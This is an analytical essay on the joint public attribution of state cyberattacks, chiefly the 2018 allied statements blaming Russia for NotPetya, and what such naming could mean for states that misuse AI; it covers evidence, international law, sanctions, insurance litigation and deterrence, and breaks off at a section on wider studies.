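# The Joint Attribution of NotPetya as a Model for Naming States That Misuse AI

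## What public attribution is and how it is meant to enforce norms

In February 2018 the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia and other allies publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya, destructive malware that had spread out of Ukraine the previous June. Hackers who work for states, or alongside them, now use artificial intelligence. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, describes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, one of several operations that the AI company Anthropic disrupted. This raises the question of whether governments could respond to such uses of AI the way they responded to NotPetya.

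Public attribution is a government's open statement that a named state or state body carried out a cyber operation. It becomes joint attribution when two or more states coordinate to name the same actor. The US Department of Justice made its first such accusation in 2014, when it charged five Chinese military hackers with spying on American companies and a labour organisation. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compares 164 accusations by four governments: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. States that are often accused now make public attributions too. In June 2023, Russia's Federal Security Service accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of compromising thousands of Apple phones to spy on Russian diplomats.

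### Three judgements in one accusation

A statement that one state hacked another rests on a technical judgement, a political judgement and sometimes a legal one. Each needs its own evidence, and a government can be sure of one but unsure of another.

The technical judgement covers which servers sent the malware, what it does, and whether parts of it match tools that investigators have seen before. According to *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, identifying the machines used in an attack is no longer difficult for the most advanced states. An essay from the Hoover Institution points out that attackers can still make the work harder by disguising their identity in "false flag" operations.

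The political judgement is about which government to blame. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, observe that knowing who carried out an attack does not settle who was responsible for it. They use a ten-point scale of state responsibility from the security scholar Jason Healey. At one end, a government helps to stop hackers on its territory. Further along, it ignores them, encourages them, gives them some support or orders them to act. At the other end, its own forces carry out the operation, with or without outside proxies. The looser the state's control, the more easily the government can deny responsibility. NotPetya is near the high end of the scale, since governments blame it on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. An attack by a group described only as "aligned" with Russia is much harder to place.

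*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) extends the problem to cyber operations that an AI system initiates. The paper treats whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as separate questions, so answering one does not settle the others. It concludes that the available evidence is not enough to answer the question of command for China, because no public record documents the chain of command for China's offensive cyber operations.

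Lawyers use the word attribution in a stricter sense, to mean attaching an act or omission to a state, and the international law of state responsibility has its own tests for when that link holds. These tests matter a great deal if the victim wants to retaliate. Under the articles that the UN's International Law Commission drafted in 2001, which *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* cites, an injured state may take countermeasures (acts that would otherwise be unlawful) only against a state responsible for a wrongful act. A government that only wants to denounce an attack, or expel diplomats over it, can leave the legal question open. *The Law & Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* argues instead that legal standards should govern any public accusation against a state, even though politics may largely determine whether the accusation becomes public.

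### The norms an accuser can cite

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, which may or may not be legally binding. The main agreed list for cyber operations is the eleven voluntary norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Experts from 20 states, including China, the United Kingdom and the United States, adopted the report by consensus, and the General Assembly then called on all UN members to follow its guidance. Russia's expert was its president's special representative for information security, so an accuser in 2018 could hold Russia to a standard that its own representative had accepted.

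The norm that applies most directly to destructive malware is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its use in providing services to the public. The United States had pushed for this norm, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. A later United Nations group, which reported in 2021, let each state decide which of its own infrastructure is critical. The group's examples included energy, water, finance, transport, telecommunications and elections.

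The wording covers only activity contrary to a state's obligations under international law, so it adds little where the law itself is in dispute. The word "intentionally" also lets a state argue that the damage was an accident, which is not an absurd defence for code that spreads by itself. Egloff and Smeets cite the Morris worm of 1988, whose author said in court that he wanted to measure the size of the internet. Because of a bug, the worm took down a large number of computers.

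States that accuse others also have duties, though light ones. After an incident, they should consider all relevant information, including the difficulty of attribution. In a separate passage on international law, the 2015 experts noted that activity originating from a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusations of wrongful acts "should be substantiated". They did not specify to whom, with what evidence or to what standard of proof. The 2021 group repeated the line, encouraged victims and suspected states to consult each other, and warned that invoking a state's responsibility involves "complex technical, legal and political considerations". Rupp and Paulus find that governments have no clear shared understanding of how to accuse responsibly, and list attribution among the disputes that kept the UN group of 2016–17 from reaching consensus.

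The list contains no means of enforcement. In *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, a 2022 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Jim Lewis concludes that a group of like-minded states must first commit to the norms and then respond together when someone breaks them. He adds that states had rarely responded together. Joint attribution is an attempt at such a response.

### What governments hope to gain by naming

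Egloff's *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* distinguishes establishing what happened ("sense-making") from influencing how others interpret it ("meaning-making"). Public attribution is meaning-making. A government could keep its findings secret or confront the attacker privately, but it goes public because it wants to influence an audience. Egloff groups the intended effects by how long they take.

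In the short term, the aim of public attribution is to counter a specific threat. Egloff gives the example of the NSA and the FBI disclosing a GRU tool for breaking into Linux computers. The GRU learned that American agencies could see the tool, and had to work out how the operation had leaked and perhaps build new tools. Disclosure also helps defenders. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, explained that network administrators have more vulnerabilities than they have time to fix, and act quickly on one when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it.

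In the medium term, governments name offenders to set rules for how states behave, and the offender may not be the main audience. Some states do not care about exposure, but governments hope that others, whether like-minded or wary of publicity, will build their own cyber forces within those rules. Egloff thinks it matters who makes the accusation, because the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, has a reputation as the most capable in the world at intercepting signals. Accusers usually keep their best evidence secret and ask the public to trust them, and coalitions such as the one that blamed Russia for NotPetya help make the accusation credible. But governments that repeat one agency's finding without checking it add political weight and no new proof.

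The long-term purpose of public attribution is to build customary international law, rules that become binding because states consistently follow them and regard them as law. To do this, an accuser has to name the rule it says was broken, as Georgia did when it called Russian intrusions a violation of its sovereignty. A statement that only calls an attack reckless or unacceptable does much less to clarify what the law forbids.

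Egloff and Smeets add some less lofty goals. A high-profile case can help an intelligence agency win a larger budget or protect its area of responsibility, and sharing secrets with allies before a joint announcement can strengthen ties with them. Governments also hope to deter other actors by convincing them that they would lose more than they would gain, though most scholars doubt that deterrence works well against cyber operations.

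Egloff and Smeets warn that more public attribution is not always better. A government that discloses an attacker's identity may lose its view into the attacker's networks, or disrupt the work of an allied agency that is secretly following the same hackers. Disclosure can also help analysts if they watch how the exposed group tries to clean up. Some attackers, they write, "can be named, but not shamed". If the terrorist group ISIS briefly knocked British government websites offline, for example, a solemn statement from London would make a trivial incident look frightening and help ISIS. A state that wants a reputation for flouting international rules might also welcome the attention. Egloff and Smeets recommend that governments set their goal in advance and weigh the risks case by case.

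In *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*, Egloff argues that governments publish some findings and withhold others for political reasons, while security companies, most of them Western, rarely expose Western operations. The public at home therefore gets a skewed picture of who attacks whom. Secrecy about evidence also makes it easy for the accused, and anyone else with a motive, to dispute the charge.

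### From detection to consequences

EU Cyber Direct's *Three Tales of Attribution in Cyberspace* describes attribution as a long process with several stages. For a joint attribution, the process can be summarized in five steps.

1. Detect. Someone notices the operation and word of it reaches a government. Victims often keep quiet, to protect their reputation or to avoid tipping off the intruder, and security companies see only the parts of the internet that their products and customers cover.
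2. Identify. Analysts combine forensic traces with other intelligence until they can tie the operation to a state with enough confidence to act.
3. Agree among allies. Governments share sensitive evidence, decide whether they believe it, and settle who will speak, when and in what words.
4. Publish. The accusers choose how much to reveal. Technical detail persuades outsiders and helps other victims to defend themselves, but it also teaches the attacker how investigators work.
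5. Impose a cost. The options run from the embarrassment of the statement itself to criminal charges and sanctions.

The difficulty of each step depends on the case. A worm that wipes computers is easy to notice, so after a destructive attack the effort goes into identifying the attacker and reaching agreement. With an espionage campaign, the first step, detection, may take years. Governments can most easily skip the last step, since they can issue a statement without it, although Rupp and Paulus note that sanctions and other responses often build on attribution.

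### Four ways of naming together

Allies can coordinate attribution closely or hardly at all. *Re-ordering accountability* (2026), an article in *Contemporary Security Policy*, distinguishes four modes of coordination: synchronised national statements, alliance or regional endorsements, joint technical advisories and joint action packages. Familiar cases fit these modes, though the article may classify them differently.

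In synchronised national statements, each government speaks in its own name at about the same time, as Russia's accusers did over NotPetya. In an alliance or regional endorsement, a body such as NATO or the European Union adds its support. Both took part in July 2021, when the United States and its allies blamed China for activity that included the hack of Microsoft's Exchange email software (*United States Joins with Allies, Including NATO, to Attribute Malicious Cyber Activities*, 2021). Strictly speaking, an endorsement supports another state's attribution without announcing a separate finding, so a long list of supporters does not necessarily mean that many states investigated.

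Joint technical advisories come from security agencies rather than foreign ministries and are written primarily for network defenders. *Espionage or War Preparation?* (Burton, 2026) recounts that in August 2025, 23 agencies from 13 countries warned that intrusions into telecommunications networks could let Chinese intelligence services track targets worldwide. A joint action package combines the accusation with measures against the attacker. In a 2026 case, according to the newsletter *Cyber Operations*, American and German agencies jointly warned that a GRU unit had hijacked roughly 18,000 home routers, and the FBI disrupted the network with a court's authorisation. This case fits only loosely because the disruption was American rather than joint.

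*Re-ordering accountability* identifies twenty joint attributions between 2015 and 2025 in the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a public database. As of August 2023, the same database listed 259 incidents that a victim's government had attributed, by Rupp and Paulus's count, so joint attribution remains the exception. Alliance endorsements are the most common form, while technical advisories and broader coalitions are becoming more common. This growth is uneven. EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* found no joint attributions that year for incidents targeting the European Union, which it put down to a lack of coordination.

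The targets of attribution have also changed. Early cases mostly concerned disruptive operations linked to Russia, but from 2023 onward, espionage and intrusions into critical infrastructure linked to China became more prominent. This gives joint attribution a weaker basis, because the infrastructure norm forbids damage and impairment, and copying data does neither. Egloff and Smeets advise against starting with espionage when the aim is to explain which conduct is illegitimate, since most states spy and international law does little to regulate spying in peacetime.

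Intrusions into infrastructure fall between spying and sabotage. In February 2024 three American agencies assessed with high confidence that a group known as Volt Typhoon was positioning itself inside infrastructure networks to disrupt them in a future crisis. China's government called the group an international ransomware gang. Burton finds that the same access can serve spying or sabotage, and that the choice of victims is the strongest evidence of which the intruders intend. To invoke the norm in such a case, an accuser has to show both who the intruders were and what they were planning.

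## The NotPetya attack and the statements of February 2018

NotPetya began spreading on 27 June 2017 through software that people and companies in Ukraine use to file taxes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NotPetya* entry in its database of state-sponsored incidents. The attackers had hidden a data-encrypting tool inside the legitimate program. A ransom demand made the attack look like ordinary crime at first, but victims had no way to recover their data, even if they paid. Help Net Security's *UK government officially blames Russia for NotPetya attack* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore describes NotPetya as a destructive attack rather than ransomware.

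The malware spread from Ukraine to companies that did business there, and then to many others. DW's *UK, US blame Russia for 'NotPetya' cyberattack* (2018) reports that it affected about 60 countries. The Council on Foreign Relations (2018) pointed out that the malware exploited a Microsoft software flaw made public by a leak of US National Security Agency tools. This was awkward for the United States, which later blamed Russia for the attack. Companies that reported losses included the Danish shipping firm Maersk, the American drug maker Merck, the delivery company FedEx and the food company Mondelez. SecurityWeek's *U.S., Canada, Australia Attribute NotPetya Attack to Russia* also lists Rosneft, the Russian state oil company.

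Estimates of the total cost differ by a factor of ten. *Responding to "the Most Destructive and Costly Cyberattack in History"* (2018), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, puts the worldwide cost at over $1 billion and Ukraine's share at 0.5% of its GDP. *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) cites a figure of more than $10 billion from the journalist Andy Greenberg, who took it from a White House assessment. *No Meeting of Minds in Munich Over Cyberattacks* (Maurer, 2018) gives losses of $300 million each for Maersk and Merck in 2017 alone.

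Another widely repeated figure, from the security firm ESET, is that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine (Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018)). If this refers to money, it is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because half a percent of Ukraine's GDP was then less than $600 million, far less than 80% of $10 billion. ESET's figure more plausibly describes infected machines, with much of the financial loss falling on multinational companies elsewhere.

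### The accusations

Ukraine was the first to accuse Russia. On 1 July 2017 its security service, the SBU, blamed Russia's "special services" for the attack. It said the same hackers had attacked the Ukrainian power grid in December 2016, and that this time they aimed to destroy data and spread panic.

Ukraine's Western partners took another seven and a half months to agree publicly. In January 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had blamed the Russian military with high confidence. Computer Weekly's *UK Foreign Office minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* dates that finding to the previous November. If that is right, American intelligence had reached its conclusion about three months before the White House made an official statement. In December 2017 the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand issued coordinated statements blaming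 North Korea for WannaCry, a ransomware attack that had disrupted British hospitals that May. NotPetya was therefore not the first joint attribution, although Maurer still saw governments' willingness to accuse another state together as a significant shift.

The United Kingdom issued the first of the February 2018 statements on 15 February. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* is unusually clear in separating the intelligence assessment from the political judgment. According to its end notes, the NCSC assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible", which SecurityWeek noted is the highest level of certainty British analysts use. Given this assessment "and the broader context", the government went further and judged that the Russian government, "the Kremlin", was responsible, but it did not explain what the context was.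 A reader can accept the NCSC's assessment and still ask who in Moscow approved the attack and whether they expected it to spread beyond Ukraine.

The White House followed within hours. Eichensehr notes that the two governments had planned to publish together, but the Americans delayed because of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida. The four-sentence White House statement calls NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", says that the Russian military launched it as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, and promises "international consequences". It mentions no intelligence agency and no level of confidence. The British had spoken in general terms of "imposing costs" on attackers, but only the Americans threatened consequences for this attack. Asked what these would be, an official replied, "We are not going to forecast our moves" (Government Executive's *White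 House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018)).

Other governments spoke on the same day or the next. The table sets out whom each one blamed and on what basis.

| State | Date | Whom it blamed | Basis it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1 July 2017 | Russian special services | Its security service's investigation |
| United Kingdom | 15 February 2018 | The Russian military and the Kremlin | NCSC assessment and "broader context" |
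| United States | 15 February 2018 | The Russian military | None stated |
| Denmark | 15 February 2018 | Russia | Danish, British and other intelligence |
| Canada | 15 February 2018 | "Actors in Russia" | Its signals intelligence agency's assessment |
| Australia | 16 February 2018 | Russian state-sponsored actors | Its own agencies, and consultation with the US and UK |
| New Zealand | 16 February 2018 | The Russian government | Its partners' attribution |
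| Estonia | 16 February 2018 | Russia | The British announcement |
| Lithuania | 15 February 2018 | Russia | The British announcement |

The last three are endorsements. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, said that its partners had attributed the attack to Russia and that it supported them (GCSB's *New Zealand joins international condemnation of NotPetya cyber-attack*). Estonia's foreign minister condemned the attack after London's announcement and called on Russia to respect international law (The Baltic Times' *Estonia condemns Russia's cyberattack against Ukraine* (2018)). In an interview, a Lithuanian deputy defence minister applauded the British decision and urged governments to freeze the culprits' assets to compensate victims (Lithuania Tribune's *Disclosed Russian links to NotPetya attack allow compensation claims*).

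Canada's statement, issued by its signals intelligence agency (CSE, 2018), differs from the others. It presents an independent assessment, but only that "actors in Russia" were responsible for *developing* the malware. It does not say that those actors worked for the state or that they released the malware. Read strictly, this is not a public attribution, since it names no state or state body as responsible. The ambiguity was gone by October 2020, when Global Affairs Canada's *Canada expresses concern over pattern of malicious cyber activity* (2020) listed NotPetya among the attacks for which Canada had "exposed Russia's responsibility".

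The Australian Government (2018) condemned "Russia's use" of NotPetya but blamed "state sponsored actors", a phrase that could cover hired or tolerated hackers as well as soldiers. None of the Five Eyes governments named the GRU in February 2018, although ICDS wrote a week later that they had.

These differences help explain why sources disagree on how many states took part. ICDS counts six: the Five Eyes and Denmark. In the Carnegie Endowment commentary *What Makes This Attribution of Chinese Hacking Different* (2021), Lonergan says seven without listing them. The Council on Foreign Relations database also has seven, but it includes Ukraine, Estonia and Lithuania and leaves out Canada and New Zealand. Eichensehr names eight in the February round, plus Ukraine. In that round, only the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and Australia accused the Russian state or its military without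 basing the charge on someone else's finding. Even these four were not fully independent, because Australia had consulted the United Kingdom and the United States, and Denmark's defence minister credited British as well as Danish intelligence (Associated Press' *UK Blames Russian Military for 'Malicious' Cyberattack* (2018)).

### Law, evidence and Russia's denial

None of the statements named a rule of international law that Russia had broken. The British and the Estonians came closest when they complained that Russia had disregarded Ukraine's sovereignty. But in May 2018 the UK's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he was not persuaded that sovereignty creates a specific prohibition on cyber operations, so it is hard to read the British complaint as a legal charge. Denmark's defence minister said that the attack should "be compared with a military attack", but did not claim a right of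 self-defence.

The accusers also did not cite the UN norm against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure, though Canada and Australia both mentioned attacks on such infrastructure. The norm fits the damage in Ukraine better than the wider spread. The British described Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors as the primary targets, which makes the damage there look intentional. They attributed the wider spread to "indiscriminate design" and "reckless release". Recklessness is a lesser charge than intent, and the losses at Rosneft suggest that the attackers did not choose all their victims.

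Commentators outside government were more willing to say what Russia had violated. ICDS argued that Russia had broken the infrastructure norm, and cited the legal scholar Michael Schmitt's view that malware which destroys or alters data violates the target country's sovereignty. On that view, the victim states could have taken proportionate countermeasures after first calling on Russia to stop. Eight months after the attack there was little left to stop, so countermeasures would have had a purpose only if the victims treated NotPetya as part of a continuing campaign or sought compensation. ICDS thought it unclear whether the damage was serious enough to count as an armed attack, and noted that governments had not discussed the question in public.

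The statements also contained no technical evidence. The NCSC said it had seen "several indicators" of a high level of planning, research and technical capability (WiredGov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018)), but did not say what they were. Such signs suggest a capable attacker but do not by themselves identify Russia.

Dmitry Peskov, President Putin's spokesman, "categorically" denied the accusations and called them baseless and part of a "Russophobic campaign" lacking any evidence. The Russian ambassador in London instead accused other countries of ignoring Russia's proposals for a treaty on cybercrime. Russia could be expected to issue a blanket denial whether or not it was guilty, so outsiders can learn very little from it. The complaint about evidence carries more weight, because people with no sympathy for Moscow shared it.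 ICDS, which had no doubt about Russia's guilt, wrote that Russia had no reason to change its rhetoric or behaviour as long as the accusers kept "hard evidence" to themselves.

Governments usually answer that publishing evidence would expose how they got it. Eichensehr accepts that this concern is legitimate and will sometimes keep a government from making an accusation, but she doubts that it justifies making one without publishing evidence. American indictments of foreign hackers have often included considerable detail, and governments can use the long technical reports that private security companies publish without classified sources, instead of revealing their own. Withholding evidence can also make an accusation less credible. When the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, it published so little that several security experts openly doubted the finding, and it then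 had to release more.

Eichensehr proposes that international law require any state that publicly accuses another of a cyberattack to disclose enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. Outsiders could do this by repeating the analysis with the evidence the accuser provides or by combining that evidence with information of their own. She compares the amount of evidence required to the civil standard of proof in American courts, under which a claim must be more likely true than not, but adds that others must be able to verify the claim. This would be the minimum even for a state that planned nothing beyond the accusation, and a state preparing a forceful response would need to show more.

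She also argues that accusations without evidence can weaken the norms themselves. If a power grid fails and the government falsely blames a rival without evidence, the rival cannot refute details that nobody has published. The accuser can later cite the incident as proof that states do attack power grids, and claim that it may do the same. Asking others to trust an accusation also works only among allies, because other governments lack the same reason for confidence. When Georgia's allies blamed Russia for a later attack, the Czech foreign ministry said it had no primary forensic evidence but "no reason to doubt" its allies.

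The proposal has drawbacks, some of which Eichensehr acknowledges. It might reduce the number of accusations, which she thinks is an acceptable trade for making them more credible. It would also burden states with weaker cyber agencies, and she suggests that an international body could help them investigate. The bigger obstacle is political. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands all maintain that the law does not require accusers to reveal their evidence, and Eichensehr agrees that this is current law for cyberattacks that fall short of an armed attack.

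The February 2018 statements would fail her test. Security companies could examine the malware, and some had linked it to earlier attacks on Ukraine. Outsiders most needed help checking the link between the hackers behind those attacks and the Russian military, but the governments asserted it without giving evidence.

### Sanctions and charges

The promised consequences arrived in pieces over the next two and a half years.

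On 15 March 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned five Russian organisations and 19 people, including the GRU and several of its senior officers, mainly for interference in the 2016 American election. In a briefing transcript held by The American Presidency Project, officials said that the sanctions "also target" destructive attacks such as NotPetya, which had left several American hospitals unable to create electronic records for more than a week. The sanctions probably changed little in practice for the GRU, because the Obama administration had already sanctioned it in December 2016.

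On 11 June 2018 the Treasury sanctioned five more Russian organisations and three people. The Council on Foreign Relations database describes the organisations as believed to have assisted the hackers behind NotPetya. The Treasury's announcement makes a weaker connection. It accused the targets of supporting the Federal Security Service (FSB), a different agency from the GRU, or of having ties to those who did. It mentioned NotPetya as an example of Russia's destabilising cyber activity.

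The European Union first used its cyber sanctions on 30 July 2020, when it listed six people and three organisations over several attacks. For NotPetya, it listed the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technologies and froze its assets in the EU. One reason for the delay is that the EU had no sanctions designed for cyberattacks until May 2019. The decision that created them distinguishes between sanctioning a person or body and attributing an attack to a state, so the EU could punish part of Russia's military without formally holding Russia responsible.

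On 19 October 2020, the US Department of Justice announced charges against six GRU officers over NotPetya and a series of other attacks. Prosecutors identified the officers by name and military unit, described what each had done, and put the losses of three American and European victims alone at nearly $1 billion. An indictment is only an accusation, and a grand jury needs only probable cause to approve one. But this one gave outsiders far more to check than the statements of February 2018 had, which supports Eichensehr's argument that governments can often publish details without ruining their sources. However, it came more than three years after the attack, when some of those sources may have mattered less.

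### The insurance cases

None of these measures compensated the companies that NotPetya had hit. Merck and Mondelez sued their property insurers for refusing to pay. The policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its military, in peace as well as in war. The White House statement that the Russian military had launched the attack was useful to the insurers, although a press release is not proof in court.

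Mondelez had claimed more than $100 million from its insurer, Zurich. They settled in October 2022 without disclosing the terms, so the court in that case did not rule on whether the exclusion applied.

Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion, several times the early estimate. In December 2021 a New Jersey judge ruled in its case against its insurers that the war exclusion did not apply, because courts had only ever applied such clauses to something like traditional warfare. The judge added that insurers knew states were carrying out cyberattacks and could have excluded them explicitly, but had kept the old wording.

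A state appeals court upheld the decision in May 2023, when about $700 million was still in dispute. It held that the exclusion applied only if military action was involved in some way, and that a government's ill will was not enough. The exclusion did not cover an attack delivered through a civilian company's accounting software, whether a private group or a government was behind it. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the allies were right about Russia. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before New Jersey's supreme court could hear the case.

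## Whether naming states has changed what they do

A state that weighs the consequences will attack if its gain, after subtracting the resources the operation uses, exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the damage it would suffer if exposed. These quantities are all the attacker's own estimates. Public attribution mainly raises the chance of exposure, so whether it deters an attacker depends on how much damage the attacker expects exposure to do.

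Naming attackers more reliably deters few attacks if being named does them little harm. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack is worth 100 to the attacker, and that a public accusation causes it a loss of 5 through embarrassment and diplomatic trouble. If victims name the attacker half the time, the expected loss is 2.5. Better intelligence that raises the chance to 95% raises the expected loss only to 4.75, so the attack is still worth about 95. Even at 95%, the loss from being named would have to exceed 105 to deter this attack. With a loss of 5, naming deters only attacks worth less than 4.75 to the attacker.

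Hanson (2018), in *Naming and shaming the unshameable*, made the same point two months after the NotPetya statements. He wrote that if the only penalty for arson were publicity, arsonists would soon learn that they faced no other consequences, and some might enjoy the fame. Hanson counted three joint accusations in four months and complained that the allies only named the culprits. That was slightly unfair, since the United States had sanctioned the GRU a month earlier, though mostly by repeating older sanctions. Because governments already take months to accuse someone, he suggested that they could wait a little longer and agree on penalties first.

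### Russian operations after February 2018

The GRU was active within weeks of the NotPetya statements, and may never have stopped. According to the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, published in October 2018, it tried to break into the British Foreign Office's computers in March 2018. In April it tried to get into a British defence laboratory and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and in May it sent OPCW staff emails that impersonated the Swiss authorities. Four GRU officers flew to the Netherlands for the April attempt on the OPCW, as Nguyen (2022) recounts in *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*. Eight months after the NotPetya statements, the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said that the GRU acted with "a feeling of impunity and without consequences".

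| Operation | Date | Who blamed Russia | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing attack on the British Foreign Office | March 2018 | United Kingdom | October 2018 |
| Attempts on the OPCW | April and May 2018 | Netherlands, United Kingdom | October 2018 |
| Attack on Georgian websites and broadcasters | 28 October 2019 | Georgia, United States, United Kingdom, Australia and others | February 2020 |
| Attack on the satellite company Viasat | 24 February 2022 | European Union, United Kingdom, United States and others | May 2022 |

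The 2018 operations are weak evidence that naming failed to change Russia's behaviour, because they were attempts at spying, which the NotPetya statements had not condemned, and the GRU may have planned some of them before the statements were issued in February. The attack on Georgia is stronger evidence. It forced thousands of websites offline and kept two national television stations off the air for several hours, according to Emerging Europe's *No surprises*. Britain's NCSC attributed it to the GRU team known as Sandworm, whose members American prosecutors later charged over NotPetya.

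The accusations had become more specific by then. In February 2018 none of the Five Eyes had named the GRU, but two years later Britain and Australia both did. The Australian Government's *Attribution of malicious cyber activity in Georgia by Russian Military Intelligence* (2020) presented Australia's own finding, reached in consultation with allies. Estonia's foreign minister endorsed the charge and called the operations unlawful (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement of the Foreign Minister of the Republic of Estonia Urmas Reinsalu*, 2020).

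The Viasat attack disabled satellite modems about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine. It cut off customers across Europe, and operators in Germany lost remote contact with thousands of wind turbines. The allies blamed Russia on 10 May 2022, less than three months later, compared with almost four months for the cyberattacks on Georgia and nearly eight for NotPetya. Exposure had become faster and apparently more certain, yet Russia still went ahead. The calculation predicts this when exposure does a state little harm compared with what the attack gains. One more accusation can hardly have mattered to a government that was about to invade its neighbour and expected severe sanctions for doing so.

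### Why there has been no second NotPetya

Russia has not released another worm on NotPetya's scale, and a defender of naming could count this as a success. The Georgian and Viasat attacks partly fit that reading because neither used code that spread by itself around the world, although the damage from the Viasat attack still crossed borders.

Another explanation is that NotPetya hurt Russian companies too. But in October 2017, four months after NotPetya, the GRU released BadRabbit, which disrupted the Kyiv metro and encrypted hard drives at Russia's central bank and two Russian media outlets. Losses at home had evidently not deterred the GRU by then. The timing therefore slightly favours naming as the explanation, since the GRU released two such programs before the February 2018 statements and nothing comparable afterwards. However, two cases are very little evidence, and the statements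 were not the only change. Companies also patched the Windows flaw that NotPetya had used, and Russia may have feared that another global worm would provoke NATO.

Chance may also explain why no worm as damaging as NotPetya has appeared since February 2018. If such worms appeared at random about once a decade (another invented figure), the probability of seeing none in those almost nine years would be about 40%, even if naming had no effect.

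### China and Microsoft Exchange

The allied statements of 19 July 2021 on Chinese hacking, including the mass break-in to Microsoft Exchange email servers, came from a much larger coalition than the NotPetya statements did. Soesanto (2021), in *The 19th of July*, compared the July statements and found much less unity than the news coverage suggested.

All of the Five Eyes mentioned Exchange, but they blamed different actors. Australia and Canada blamed China's Ministry of State Security, the White House blamed hackers affiliated with the ministry, and the United Kingdom and New Zealand blamed "Chinese state-sponsored actors". The European Union referred only to activity undertaken from Chinese territory, which it urged China to stop. NATO acknowledged the American, British and Canadian accusations without adopting them, and said it was willing to continue a constructive dialogue with China.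 Japan did not mention Exchange, probably because few Japanese organisations were exposed. A researcher had counted 194 vulnerable servers there, out of about 167,000 worldwide. But Japan did make its first independent finding against China in a joint campaign, over a hacking group called APT40.

The first complaint in the White House statement was that China employed criminal hackers who also stole for themselves. Australia was the only ally to repeat it. Soesanto suspects that Washington used the Exchange hack, which had affected nearly everyone, to gather support for its criminal case against four members of APT40. That case covered hacking from 2011 to 2018, and 15 of its 22 listed targets were in the United States, so most Europeans had little at stake.

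Soesanto also tracked government accounts on Twitter. Nine of the 27 EU members posted nothing about the EU's declaration, and only eight of the 21 countries in both the EU and NATO publicly supported both organisations' statements. Tweets are a crude measure of support, since these governments had already allowed the statements to be issued in their name. But the Chinese foreign ministry may have noticed the gaps. Its spokesman responded to the Americans, mentioned NATO only when asked, and said nothing about the EU's declaration.

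Two days later, France's cybersecurity agency warned that a different group, APT31, was in the middle of a large campaign against French organisations. This is weak evidence about deterrence, because nobody calls off a running operation in two days. Better evidence comes from the following years, when American agencies found Volt Typhoon inside infrastructure networks and intruders linked to China entered telecommunications companies around the world. In July 2025 Microsoft reported that Chinese state hackers were exploiting new flaws in SharePoint, another of its server products. OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work* (2024) endorsed the view that accusations had stopped working against states such as China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

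A more united front might have worked better than the July 2021 statements, which show that a long list of signatories can hide disagreement about what the accused did wrong. China could not have told from the statements which conduct it would have to give up to satisfy all its accusers.

### Iran and Albania

In July 2022 a cyberattack knocked out the Albanian government's websites and online public services. Albania hosts several thousand members of an exiled Iranian opposition group, which gave Iran a motive. On 7 September the Albanian government blamed Iran, broke off diplomatic relations and gave Iranian diplomats 24 hours to leave. The United States and the United Kingdom backed the accusation, and two days later the US Treasury sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry. Iran denied involvement.

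Within days, a second attack disrupted the system Albanian police use to record border crossings. American agencies judged that it was probably retaliation for the accusation and the break in relations. A group calling itself Homeland Justice, which American officials regard as a front for Iran, later claimed further attacks, including one on Albania's parliament in December 2023.

So in this case naming may have provoked an attack. Albania also imposed a real penalty when it named Iran, which complicates Hanson's argument that penalties were what naming had lacked. One possible reply is that Albania used its strongest diplomatic measure all at once and had little left to threaten Iran with. Another is that Iran cared more about the exiles than about its embassy in Tirana.

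In *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution*, Baram (2025) uses the Albanian case and data on official attributions from 2000 to 2023 to argue that repeated accusations can add up to a common practice through which states signal what they will not accept. This claim concerns how accusers behave, so it could be true even if Iran never changed course.

### What wider studies find

Nguyen's dissertation has the most hopeful findings. It examines what she calls "bare" indictments, which are American criminal charges against foreign hackers who will probably never stand trial because their countries have no extradition treaty with the United States. She argues that these indictments can still deter hacking because they mark the accused as criminals. The label also reduces what a state gains from hacking if its motive is prestige, but not if its motive is money.

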